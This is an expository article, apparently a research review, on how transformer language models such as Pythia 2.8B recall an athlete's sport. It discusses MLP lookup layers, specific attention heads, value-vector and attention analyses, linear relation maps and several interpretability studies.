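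Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found a related result in LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. They hid the subject from the model and then restored chosen internal outputs. Restoring attention in layer 0 recovered 24 per cent of the lost probability of the right answer, restoring MLPs 1 to 8 recovered 78 per cent, and restoring both recovered 94 per cent. No single MLP layer accounted for more than about 3 per cent. Unlike Pythia, LLaDA can pass the relation back to the subject before the lookup. When the subject tokens could read only the relation in layer 0, 84 per cent of that layer's effect remained. The facts LLaDA looks up at a name therefore depend on the question, which is impossible in Pythia for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" because the name comes before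 the relation.

### The search for a readable mechanism

Google DeepMind reduced the lookup to five MLP layers, a system small enough to study neuron by neuron. The reduced model was right 86 per cent of the time on two-token names. The team says it mostly failed to explain how the model's neurons turn a pair of names into a sport.

The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons each detect a combination such as "Michael" and "Jordan" and then output all the facts the model stores about that person. Such neurons would work in parallel, without needing one another's output. But averaging out the connections between the MLPs hurt performance, especially those from MLP 2. This result alone doesn't rule out the hypothesis, since later layers might rely on MLP 2 only to make some fixed change to the embeddings.

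The team also found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model had learned, including his college, his shirt number and the film *Space Jam*. It ablated the neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 one at a time and measured the effect on each fact. If the same neurons supplied all nine facts, their effects on different facts should have been strongly correlated. The correlations were very low, except between his draft year and the year he played at the Olympics.

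Another test measured how far a neuron responds to the full name beyond its response to each part:

$$\text{excess} = E(A, B) - E(\lnot A, B) - E(A, \lnot B) + E(\lnot A, \lnot B)$$

$E$ is the neuron's average activation, $A$ means that the first name is Michael, and $B$ means that the surname is Jordan. The excess is zero for a neuron that simply adds up evidence from the two names, and positive for one that fires only for the full name. For neurons that directly affect the sport read-out, the team measured how much of the total excess came from the neuron's own nonlinear function. The median share was about 23 per cent, so most of the combining had happened in earlier layers, which contradicts the idea that these neurons do it themselves. The team warned against relying too heavily on this test, because it involved many subjective choices.

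A second hypothesis, called hash and lookup, allows for such an intermediate step. Early MLPs would scramble each name into a nearly unique code, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith, and later MLPs would match the codes to sports. In its pure form, the hypothesis predicts that a probe for sport would do no better than chance during the scrambling layers and then improve sharply. The probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly, but with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations of the same tokens, a difference that pure scrambling would not produce.

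Some evidence supported a weaker version, in which the model might do something like hashing while also adding information about sport from the start. The equation for Jordan and Duncan above can be used to measure how far a layer's output departs from a simple sum, and most of the MLPs went 60 to 70 per cent of the way to breaking that structure completely. The team thought this mixed account was possible but found it extremely hard to falsify.

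Neuron 6045 in layer 5 was partly interpretable. It usually activated more for baseball players than for other athletes: in random pairs with one of each, its activation was higher for the baseball player about 89 per cent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowers the typical probability of the right answer from about 85 to 75 per cent. The neuron partly amplifies an existing signal, because its input weights overlap with the direction that already represents baseball. When the team removed that direction and two related ones from its input, its activation was still higher for the baseball player 83 per cent of the time. But it isn't simply a baseball detector, because it also activated on unrelated text, such as "External" in the "External links" heading of Wikipedia pages.

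### Neurons for single entities

More recent work has found clearer single neurons, but for people and places rather than sports. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". When they took the top-ranked neuron for each of 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of 28.

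The researchers tested the neurons by multiplying their activations by a negative number. When they multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 entities. In the reverse experiment, they replaced the entity's name with "X", gave that position an average entity's vector and activated the original entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could normally answer, the right answer was among its top five tokens 63 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when they activated another entity's neuron.

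These are strong interventions. A factor of −3 makes a neuron push hard in the opposite direction rather than only silencing it. In the reverse experiment, the researchers tried several strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's normal departure from the average, and used the best one. The causal effects were also weaker and less consistent in the other models they tested.

This result seems to conflict with the low correlations that Google DeepMind found for Michael Jordan, since a neuron for Jordan should affect every fact about him. But the two studies used different models, and Google DeepMind ablated only MLPs 2 to 6, while many of the entity neurons in Qwen are in layers 0 and 1. A neuron for Jordan also doesn't replace the lookup, because it identifies the person and later layers still have to supply facts such as basketball and Chicago.

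### More than one route to the same fact

The 2023 account describes one block of layers for all athletes. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg instead looked for the layers that each individual fact needs. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that it had answered correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

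Their method has two parts:

1. Copy the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all the later layers at the same position. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the point where it no longer needs to process her name.
2. Up to that point, keep only some layers. Each kept layer passes its output straight to the next one, and the layers in between receive vectors from a run about Bill Gates. If the answer is still "German", the model didn't need the skipped layers. A greedy search skips as many layers as it can at each step.

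On average, the model no longer needed to process the name after layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. Most facts took more than one layer to look up. Both findings agree with the 2023 work, in which the lookup also happened early and across several MLPs.

The disagreement is about whether those layers form a fixed block. The search could skip at least one layer for 33 per cent of facts in LLaMA and 79 per cent in Qwen, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths much better than LLaMA's. The layers it kept varied with the fact. The range from layer 2 to layer 6 in Pythia may likewise be an average over 1,500 athletes, with only some of those layers needed for certain athletes.

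When the researchers let the search continue past the normal endpoint, they found a different sufficient set of layers for 80 per cent of facts in LLaMA and 83 per cent in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper, at layer 14 in LLaMA and 18 in Qwen on average. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of the normal path to the end of the alternative one also produced a working path. Google DeepMind had suggested that the MLPs after layer 6 in Pythia only boost a sport that earlier layers have looked up. If Pythia resembles these newer models, its later layers might also do the lookup when something disrupts the earlier ones. An ablation that leaves the answer intact would then not prove that the layer was unused in the normal run.

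Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether the model uses the deeper paths in ordinary runs or whether these are leftovers from training. The depth of these paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the most recent kept vector instead of one about Bill Gates, the average endpoint in LLaMA moved from layer 14 to layer 18, though the normal paths hardly changed. The greedy search can miss paths, so the count of alternatives is probably too low. Because the method treats each layer as a unit, it can't test the claim that attention assembles the name and MLPs do the lookup.

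The researchers also inserted the finished vector for the entity into the later layers while giving all the earlier layers vectors for a different entity. LLaMA then failed to give the right answer for 45 per cent of facts, and Qwen for 56 per cent. Some of these failures could come from wrong information that the early layers had already sent to later tokens. But when the researchers inserted the finished vector at every layer, which removes that conflict, the models still failed for 37 and 63 per cent of facts respectively. This test is also imperfect, because early layers don't normally receive such a vector. Later tokens therefore seem to use information from the name at several stages of processing. A probe that finds "basketball" at "Jordan" before layer 16 shows what a head there could read, but other heads may already have read information from the same token.

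### Whether related categories share layers

If layers specialised by subject, facts about basketball players might be stored in particular layers. None of these studies tested this for sports, but Burger, Hu and Le (2024) tested it for animals, human organs and car parts in *Beyond Individual Facts*. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate over 122,000 facts in narrow categories such as crows, songbirds and braking systems. They then applied the noise-and-restore method of Meng and colleagues to three sizes of GPT-2, using only the facts that each model completed correctly. The largest model completed about a fifth of the facts correctly.

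For each category, they ranked the layers by how much the MLP mattered at the subject's last token. They compared these rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Categories compared | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird categories with one another | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Dog categories with one another | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Birds with dogs | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
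| Birds with car systems | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Birds with a mixed set of facts | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

Burger and colleagues concluded that related categories have similar areas of importance. The figures for GPT-2 XL support this, but those for the smaller models don't. In GPT-2 Medium, birds resemble car systems as closely as they resemble dogs, and in GPT-2 Large, the bird categories resemble one another less than they resemble car systems. The low correlations with the mixed set may also reflect how its sentences were written, because its facts came from an older dataset.

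The study found no separate layer for each narrow category. In GPT-2 XL, the most important MLP layer was 5 for the American crow, 4 for the crow genus, 16 for the crow family and 5 again for songbirds and their relatives. A separate layer for basketball players therefore seems unlikely, but the method can't detect differences between neurons or directions within a layer.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests that such finer differences exist. The researchers fine-tuned selected parts of a model to make it forget the sport of every basketball player while keeping its other facts. Training the fact-lookup layers cut accuracy on the basketball players to 0.2 per cent and left accuracy on the other facts at 99.5 per cent. When the questions were rephrased as multiple choice, the model got 11 per cent of the basketball players right, compared with 85 per cent when the researchers had instead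 trained the parts picked out by causal tracing. Layers used for many categories can therefore hold the basketball facts in a form that training can remove separately.

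## Reading what the value vectors carry

A value vector is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning. To find out whether the value vectors at "Jordan" and "Ruth" differ in a way that affects the answer, researchers convert them into scores for words. The model already has the matrices for this:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the residual stream at the last token of the name, just before the head's layer.
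2. Multiply it by the head's value and output matrices. This gives what the head would write if its attention to that token were exactly one.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding columns for the words of interest, such as "baseball", "basketball" and "football".

The result for each word is the push $g$ that the head would give at full attention, regardless of its actual attention weight. Chughtai and colleagues consider this a fair test for subject heads because these heads attend mostly to the subject.

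### One head as a three-way classifier

The probe with which Google DeepMind followed the sport through the layers is a classifier of this kind, built from head 20 in layer 16 of Pythia 2.8B (L16H20 for short). The score for sport $w$ is

$$s_w = (x_{\text{name}} - \bar{x})\, W_V\, W_O\, u_w$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average stream over the athletes. The classifier picks the sport with the highest score.

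With the average subtracted, the classifier tests whether the head's values differ between athletes in the right direction, not whether the head alone would rank the right sport first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head's raw scores over all athletes average 1.0 for "baseball" and 3.0 for "basketball", and that one baseball player gets 2.5 and 2.8. His raw score is higher for basketball, but he is 1.5 above average for baseball and 0.2 below average for basketball, so the classifier picks baseball.

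At layer 16, this classifier was right for 98 per cent of the athletes, missing about 30 out of 1,500. The full model was right for all of them because the filter had kept only athletes it got right.

When attention is fixed at one for every athlete, L16H20's values still identify the sport almost every time, so the head can distinguish the three sports without differences in attention. This rules out the strict pattern account for this head. If that account were correct, the head would write the same thing for every athlete, the centred scores would all be close to zero, and the classifier would do little better than guessing.

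The algebra supports the same conclusion. When a head attends to a single token, its attention weight multiplies the scores for all three sports by the same positive number, which changes the size of the head's contribution but not which sport scores highest. Attention could determine the sport only if several heads each favoured a different sport and the athlete's sport determined which of them attended to the name.

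The classifier ignores the head's actual attention weights, so its 98 per cent accuracy is compatible with L16H20 attending more strongly to some athletes than to others. Attention may still affect how strongly the head promotes the right sport.

### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which sport the model ranks first. In a choice between two sports, a lead of 0.1 logits gives the right one a probability of about 52 per cent, and a lead of 5 gives it over 99 per cent, but both count as correct. Google DeepMind's team would normally have measured how much of the model's loss the simplified version recovers. They chose accuracy because they expected the later sport heads mostly to amplify L16H20's signal, which improves the loss without changing which sport ranks first. The 98 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's confidence comes from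 L16H20.

The test also covers only three words, so a head would get the same accuracy even if it raised "tennis" for every athlete or raised "his" above all the sports.

The classifier also always reads the last token of the name, while L16H20 attends to an earlier token for some athletes. In those cases, attention may help by selecting the token where the sport is available. This differs from attending more to one sport's players than to another's, but it means that full attention to the last token only approximates what the head does.

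### Values that come from another head

The same test is harder to interpret on a later head, because earlier heads have also written to the stream at the name. Google DeepMind examined this for the six heads with the largest direct effects by path patching the components that feed the stream at the last name token. For each head, the patch changed only the path through that head's OV circuit to the final logits.

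For the second to sixth most important heads, a large part of the effect came from L16H20's output at the name token. These heads include head 9 in layer 21 (L21H9), the second most important, and the narrow basketball head, L22H17.

L16H20 can supply these heads because it works at two positions. At the end of the prompt, it attends to the name and writes the sport where the model predicts the next word. At the name token, it typically attends to that same token and adds its output to the stream there, where later heads can read it. A later head's push towards a sport then splits into two parts:

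$$g_{\text{late}} = x_{\text{other}}\, W_V\, W_O\, u \;+\; a'\, x_{\text{name}}\, W_V^{16.20}\, W_O^{16.20}\, W_V\, W_O\, u$$

Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ belong to the later head, and $a'$ is L16H20's attention from the name token to itself. The vector $x_{\text{other}}$ is everything else in the stream at the name. (The formula leaves out rescaling and anything L16H20 reads from other tokens.)

The six heads therefore do not give independent readings of the athlete's sport. If the values of L21H9 separate basketball from baseball players, part of that separation comes from L16H20. To measure what L21H9 adds on its own, researchers would have to replace L16H20's output at the name with its average over athletes and repeat the test.

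The formula also shows how a difference in attention can cause a difference in values. If L16H20 attended to the name token more strongly for basketball players, $a'$ would be larger for them, and every later head that read its output would have different value vectors. Those later heads would fit the value account even though the difference began in L16H20's attention pattern. A value-based result for a late head therefore applies only to that head, and the cause may be in an earlier layer.

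L16H20's values depend mostly on the outputs of earlier MLPs at the name token, where the model looks up the sport. A few earlier heads also contribute, and they too attend from the name token to itself. L16H20 is therefore a better head than the later ones for testing whether values alone can carry the sport.

Its scores for words still describe only part of its role. Later heads could use parts of its output that don't correspond to any word, as with some of the GPT-2 heads that Huang and colleagues studied.

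### What the general sport heads write

Chughtai and colleagues ran the same test over the whole vocabulary and listed the interpretable words that each head promoted most, leaving out any below 1 per cent. The results for L16H20 and L21H9 include these:

| Subject | L16H20 | L21H9 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball, NBA | basketball, shooting, shot |
| David Beckham | soccer, FIFA, MLS | soccer, football, footballers |
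| Roger Federer | singles, ATP, tournament, tennis | tennis |
| Stephen Hawking | nothing listed | nothing listed |

(The table omits variants of the same word.)

Each head's output represents a different sport depending on the athlete. The attention weight is 1 in every case, so the difference must come from the value vectors. This explains these general sport heads well, but a head that works only for basketball players needs further explanation, because its output has to be small for other athletes.

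The cells for Hawking are empty, but his name may still give some push towards "basketball", because a push below the threshold would also leave a cell empty. The comparison is also qualitative and covers few subjects, none of them baseball or American football players.

Other entries show why a list of promoted words needs careful interpretation. For the physicist Niels Bohr, L21H9 promoted "energies", "ATP" and "energy". ATP the molecule, which stores energy in cells, fits the other two words better than the men's tennis tour of the same name. For the Colosseum, the same head promoted "fight" and, less strongly, "boxing". The head seems to respond to something broader than which sport a person plays.

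L16H20 likewise writes "NBA" together with "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues suspect that the model stores such closely related attributes in overlapping directions, and doubt that a linear method could separate them. A head's values may therefore contain several related facts about basketball rather than just the answer to "plays the sport of".

### Reading a head from its weights alone

The tests so far need a residual stream from an actual prompt. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced a method called MAPS that uses only the weights. For each head it computes

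$$M = E\, W_V\, W_O\, U$$

where $E$ contains the embedding of every token and $U$ every unembedding column. The entry for "France" and "Paris" is the score that the head would give "Paris" if it read the bare embedding of "France". To measure whether a head maps countries to capitals, the researchers take a list of such pairs and count how often the capital is among the country's top-scoring tokens. For most relations they used the top 10, or the top 25 in Llama 3.1 models, and they credited a head with a relation if at least 15 per cent of the pairs passed.

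Elhelo and Geva compared the scores with the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads on short prompts such as "This is a document about England". For countries and capitals, the correlation was 0.85, both when they forced the head to attend only to the country and when they let it attend normally. For countries and languages, the correlation was 0.76 with forced attention and 0.62 with normal attention. They suggest that some heads change function depending on the context, which a method based only on the OV circuit can't detect.

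The researchers also removed the heads that scored highest for a relation. In Pythia 12B, this reduced accuracy on capitals from 97 per cent to zero but hardly changed accuracy on other tasks. Removing random heads left accuracy on capitals at 95 per cent. This is good evidence that the scores find relevant heads, but it doesn't show that any single head is essential, because the researchers removed up to 150 at a time. Removing a whole head also removes its attention pattern, so the drop can't be attributed to the values alone.

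MAPS is less suited to the basketball case. The bare embedding of "Jordan" contains at most a hint of a sport, because the model assembles the name and looks up the sport in later layers. The matrix $M$ could show that a head turns "NBA" into "basketball", but it would probably miss the step from Michael Jordan to basketball. Elhelo and Geva tested names of several tokens for 11 relations and found that the correlations mostly held, but none of their 20 relations linked athletes to sports.

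They also found that, in Pythia 12B, 20 per cent of the heads that matched any relation matched relations from more than one of four broad categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms such as copying. A head that classifies sports well may therefore have other functions on other text, which a test restricted to sports might miss.

### Linear maps for whole relations

An OV circuit is a linear map inside one head. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map could stand in for everything the model does between the subject and the answer. The map has the form

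$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

where $s$ is the stream at the subject's last token in a middle layer and $o$ is the final state from which the model predicts the answer. To find $W$, the researchers take a few example subjects and compute how each number in $o$ responds to a small change in each number in $s$. They average these responses over the examples. The constant $b$ is the same for all subjects, and $\beta$ adjusts the strength of the part that depends on the subject.

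The measure of success is faithfulness, the share of subjects for which the map gives the same top word as the model. The maps beat random guessing on every relation and predicted the model's behaviour on most of them. Company chief executives were an exception. GPT-J named 69 of them correctly, but no linear method tested exceeded 6 per cent faithfulness, which suggests the model uses a nonlinear process for this relation.

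A faithful map for "plays the sport of" would show that the sport is easy to read from the athlete's name. It wouldn't support the value account over the others, because $W$ includes changes in attention. If $v$ is what a head would write at full attention, its output is $a v$, and a small change in the subject gives

$$\Delta(a v) \approx a\,\Delta v + v\,\Delta a$$

The first term is a change in value and the second is a change in attention, and $W$ includes both. The OV test fixes $a$ at one, so it includes only the first term.

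Later work suggests that the method affects how linear a relation appears. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe for each type of subject and relation, and tested it on unseen subjects. They found that the output embeddings of the answers are linearly encoded in the subject's representations, more strongly in the middle and late layers than in the input embeddings. They say that Hernandez and colleagues, who used only a few examples and fitted the map differently, reported no such encoding. However, L16H20 may not read everything that such a probe finds.

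Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. A linear classifier on the subject must exactly reproduce the model's probabilities for all the relevant answers, not just get the top answer right. The 98 per cent accuracy of L16H20's classifier doesn't meet this standard.

### Single relations or broader properties

A map that fits "plays the sport of" may encode that relation or a broader property that several relations share. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation.

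Christ and colleagues built a set of 79 relations with deliberate overlaps. Three of these concern the gender associated with a characteristic, an occupation or a university degree. The maps fitted to these three were interchangeable, with a faithfulness of about 0.65 in every combination. The occupation map did better on characteristics than the map fitted to characteristics. Relations involving countries formed a similar group. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, instead of encoding individual relations.

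The conclusion is strongest for relations that share a type of answer. In the original set of 47 mostly unrelated relations, most maps worked best on their own relation. Some of the overlap had little to do with meaning. For example, the map from a word to its first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, ran a more direct test that included athletes. In OLMo-3-7B, an openly released model, they separated each map into the constant $b$ and the subject term $\beta W s$. They then kept the constant from one relation and took the subject term from elsewhere: from a second relation about the same subjects, or from the neutral prompt "is known for". The figures are the numbers of correct answers:

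| Source of the subject term | Sport (24 athletes) | Position (24 athletes) | Capital (22 countries) | Largest city (22 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation | 22 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| The other relation for these subjects | 21 | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| "Is known for" | 21 | 18 | 7 | 4 |
| None (constant only) | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

For sport, the subject term hardly depends on the relation. The constant seems to supply the relation, while the subject term supplies facts about the athlete. This resembles the division between relation heads and subject heads in Pythia 2.8B. But sport and position are an easy pair, because a quarterback must be a football player. For countries whose capital isn't their largest city, the neutral prompt recovered far fewer answers.

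Sport is also an unusually prominent fact about an athlete. When Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about 318 athletes, it mentioned the right sport for 69 per cent of them. It named the right father for only 11 per cent of the people in the father relation. Across 28 relations, the linear map tended to be more faithful when the neutral prompt brought out the model's answer more readily, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The correlation was positive in all seven models they tested, though it doesn't prove that prominence causes the maps to work. L16H20's values may therefore separate sports so well partly because sport is the main thing the model associates with an athlete. A head that supplies a less prominent fact might depend more on attention.

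## Checking whether attention depends on the athlete's sport

Researchers can compare attention patterns directly, without translating them into words. At the token "of", a head gives each earlier token a weight between zero and one, and researchers can average these weights separately for basketball players, baseball players and physicists. It is harder to choose prompts so that a difference between the averages has only one likely cause.

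### Comparing attention across prompts

The measurement should sum the attention weights over all tokens in the athlete's name. For some athletes, L16H20 attends to a token before the last one, so measuring only the last token would understate its attention to the name.

| What changes | Example | What a difference would suggest | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sport | Michael Jordan, then Babe Ruth, with "plays the sport of" | Selectivity by subject category | The model knows one group of athletes better |
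| The question | Jordan's sport, then his country | Selectivity by relation category | Words in the new question draw attention away from the name |
| Athlete or not | Jordan, then Stephen Hawking, with "is from the country of" | A response to athletes in general | Fame, or the length of the name |

The comparison with Hawking works better for a question about countries, because "Stephen Hawking plays the sport of" is an odd sentence and an attention head may respond to the oddness.

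Weights can also hide differences. Suppose a head divides nearly all its attention between the name and a resting position. If $s$ stands for the attention score, the number that goes into the softmax, the weight on the name is

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{name}} - s_{\text{rest}})}}$$

If the gap between the scores is 5 for basketball players and 3 for baseball players, the weights are 0.99 and 0.95, and the head seems to treat the two groups alike. If the gaps are 1 and −1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The gaps differ by 2 in both cases, so researchers should compare the scores as well as the weights.

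### Key or query

The athlete's sport can enter an attention score through the key at the name, whereas the question can enter only through the query. (The question can also change the weight on the name by adding words that compete for attention.)

The athlete can affect the query too. L16H20 writes the sport into the residual stream at the end of the prompt, so a head in layer 19 or 22 may compute its query from a stream that already contains "basketball". If such a head attends more to Jordan than to Ruth, the cause could be the key, the query or a match between the two.

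A researcher can distinguish these cases using only recorded queries and keys, by multiplying Jordan's query by Ruth's key, Ruth's query by Jordan's key, and so on for every pair of athletes. The sport enters at the name if the resulting score depends on whose key is used, and at the end of the prompt if it depends on whose query is used. A score that is high only when both athletes play basketball would indicate matching. The names should be at the same distance from the end of the prompt, because many models adjust the scores for position.

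### The basketball head and the baseball head

Google DeepMind's team came across two sport-specific heads while plotting attention patterns. The prompts were sorted by sport, and some heads seemed to be active for only part of the list. A breakdown of direct effects by sport confirmed this. Head 24 in layer 19 (L19H24) was consistently important only for baseball players, and L22H17 only for basketball players, though L22H17 also mattered for some baseball players. The team didn't investigate what distinguished those baseball players, because the project was about how the model looks up a sport.

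Path patching could explain part of this overlap, because it also makes a basketball head look important when the second athlete plays basketball. But L22H17 would then look important for American football players too, and the team doesn't report that it did. The head may really fire for certain baseball players, perhaps because of their names. A name can affect a head this way. When Chughtai and colleagues read the values of L17H17, a country head, at the end of "Michael Jordan", the top words included "Jordan" and "Nile", as if the surname were the country.

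They also examined L22H17's attention and values. On prompts about Michael Jordan, the head attended to his name with very high probability whether the question was about his sport, his country or his language. It attended less to the names of players of other sports, though the paper gives no figure for the difference.

The head's values are also selective. With attention fixed at one, L22H17 promoted "basketball", "NBA" and "basket" for Jordan. No word passed the 1 per cent threshold for the footballer David Beckham, for Stephen Hawking or for the Eiffel Tower. The tennis player Roger Federer is a partial exception, because the head promoted "court", "final" and "serve" for him. Basketball was the only sport named, but these words fit tennis, so the head's values contain more than a single basketball signal.

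L22H17 is therefore selective in both its attention pattern and its values, as the joint account predicts, but this doesn't show that both kinds of selectivity affect the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head gives Jordan's name a weight of 0.9 and a baseball player's name a weight of 0.3. If full attention to the baseball player's name would push the answer towards "basketball" by only 0.1, raising its weight to 0.9 increases the head's contribution from 0.03 to 0.09, which hardly matters. If full attention would give a push of 1.0, the contribution rises from 0.3 to 0.9, so the low attention had been preventing a sizeable error. The published word lists for L22H17 include no baseball or American football player, so they don't show which case is more accurate. Neither study changed the head's attention and its values separately.

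The selectivity in attention and in the value vector may also have the same source. L22H17's key and value matrices read the same residual stream, so the basketball signal that L16H20 writes at the athlete's name could both raise the attention and contribute to the value vector. Google DeepMind traced the inputs to the head's values but not to its keys. Repeating the path patching with only the path into the key would test whether the same signal also raises the attention.

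The evidence that L22H17's attention doesn't depend on the question is also limited, because it comes from one very famous basketball player whose name always received a very high attention weight. Because the softmax curve flattens near 1, a question about countries could lower the attention score noticeably without lowering the weight much. Less famous players, to whom the head attends less strongly, would provide a more sensitive test.

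### Attention that follows the question

Geva and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the relation influences which attribute the heads extract. If this happened mainly through changes in attention, a sport head would attend to "Jordan" when the question is about his sport but not when it is about his country.

In Pythia 2.8B, L17H2 comes closest to this. This country head attends more to Jordan when the prompt asks for a place, and it is almost the reverse of L22H17. Its values work for many kinds of subject. When it attends fully to the subject, it promotes "USA" and "Chicago" for Jordan, "England" for Hawking, and "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum. Chughtai and colleagues found few other heads of this kind and considered the mechanism relatively unimportant in their examples.

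This was a disappointment for the project's original aim. The researchers had been looking for heads that share work, so that a model could retrieve more kinds of fact than it has heads. A simplified version of their example shows how steering by the question would make this possible. Take two heads and three kinds of answer:

| | Sport | Country | League |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head X adds | 1 | 2 | −2 |
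| Head Y adds | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Both together | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the question about sport activates both heads, X and Y, the model outputs the sport. If the question about country activates only X, it outputs the country, and if the question about the league activates only Y, it outputs the league. Two heads can then supply three kinds of fact, but only because the question controls which of them attends to the subject. The researchers concluded that Pythia 2.8B used too little of this control for the idea to work.

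The conclusion is based on a small set of prompts and one main model. The 2026 work on facts that change over time suggests that the question may affect attention more in other models.

### Categories in a larger model

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, compared attention heads across categories in GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and Pythia 6.9B. Their prompts contradicted facts the models had learned, as in "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". For each head, they measured whether its output at the last token favoured the false answer or the true one.

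In GPT-2, the main heads varied in strength across categories but stayed important in all of them. To separate the effects of the subject and the answer, the researchers compared sets of 124 prompts that differed in only one of the two. Changing the answer's category, such as from a place to a language, made far more difference than changing the subject's category.

Some heads in Pythia 6.9B were much more selective, with a large influence in certain categories and almost none in others. L24H5 favoured the false answer in some categories and the true one in others. Its average effect over the whole dataset was only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search based on averages would have missed it. An average over all athletes could also hide a head that is selective for basketball players.

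Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow, but say this needs to be tested on models of several sizes from one family. Their two models differ in architecture and training as well as size. Their prompts also test whether a head copies or suppresses a word already in the text, which is a different task from recalling Jordan's sport.

Their measure is the head's total effect on two logits, so it can't show whether a category changed the attention, the values or both. The subject categories are also much broader than basketball players and baseball players. Those two groups also have different answers on a prompt about sport, so such a prompt can't separate selectivity by subject from selectivity by answer. However, L22H17 attends to Jordan even when the answer should be a country, so its attention seems to depend on the athlete rather than on the required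 answer.

### Whether the model knows the name

A name can attract attention for reasons unrelated to sport. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active directions, or features, from a large learned set. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning.

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In all four categories, some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, a known-entity feature fired on "Michael Jordan", while an unknown-entity feature fired on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated known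 from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

In the 2-billion-parameter model, two heads that extract attributes, L18H5 and L20H3, attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. To test whether the "known" and "unknown" features affect this attention, the researchers added each feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name. They added a random vector of the same length for comparison. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced attention even for entities the model knew, while adding the "known" feature increased it. The "unknown" features had a weaker effect in the 9-billion-parameter model.

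Ferrando and colleagues suggest that these features work through the keys. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the keys. Changing the residual stream at the name also changes the value vectors and the information that later heads carry from the name to the end of the prompt, where the query forms.

The features are general, so they can't make a head attend to basketball players because of their sport, but they can produce a misleading difference in a comparison by sport. If the basketball players in a dataset are more familiar to the model than the baseball players, heads of this kind will attend to the basketball players more. Google DeepMind's 50 per cent threshold removes most unfamiliar athletes, but one group can still be more familiar than the other. Matching the athletes on how confidently the model recalls other facts about them, such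 as their country, would reduce the problem.

The layer 1 MLP in Pythia may add a second general signal, which marks a name as an athlete's. A head could therefore respond to a name because it is familiar, because it belongs to an athlete, or because it belongs to a basketball player. Only the last would support the pattern account.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a way to see which of these signals a head uses. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from the end of the prompt and one from the name:

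$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{i,k} \alpha_i\, \beta_k\; f_i\, W_Q\, W_K^{\top} f_k^{\top} + \text{remaining terms}$$

Here $f_i$ and $f_k$ are feature directions, $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the end of the prompt, and $\beta_k$ is the strength of feature $k$ at the name. The remaining terms come from constants and from the part of the residual stream that the features don't reproduce. A researcher can sort the feature pairs by the size of their contributions to see which ones raised or lowered the attention score most.

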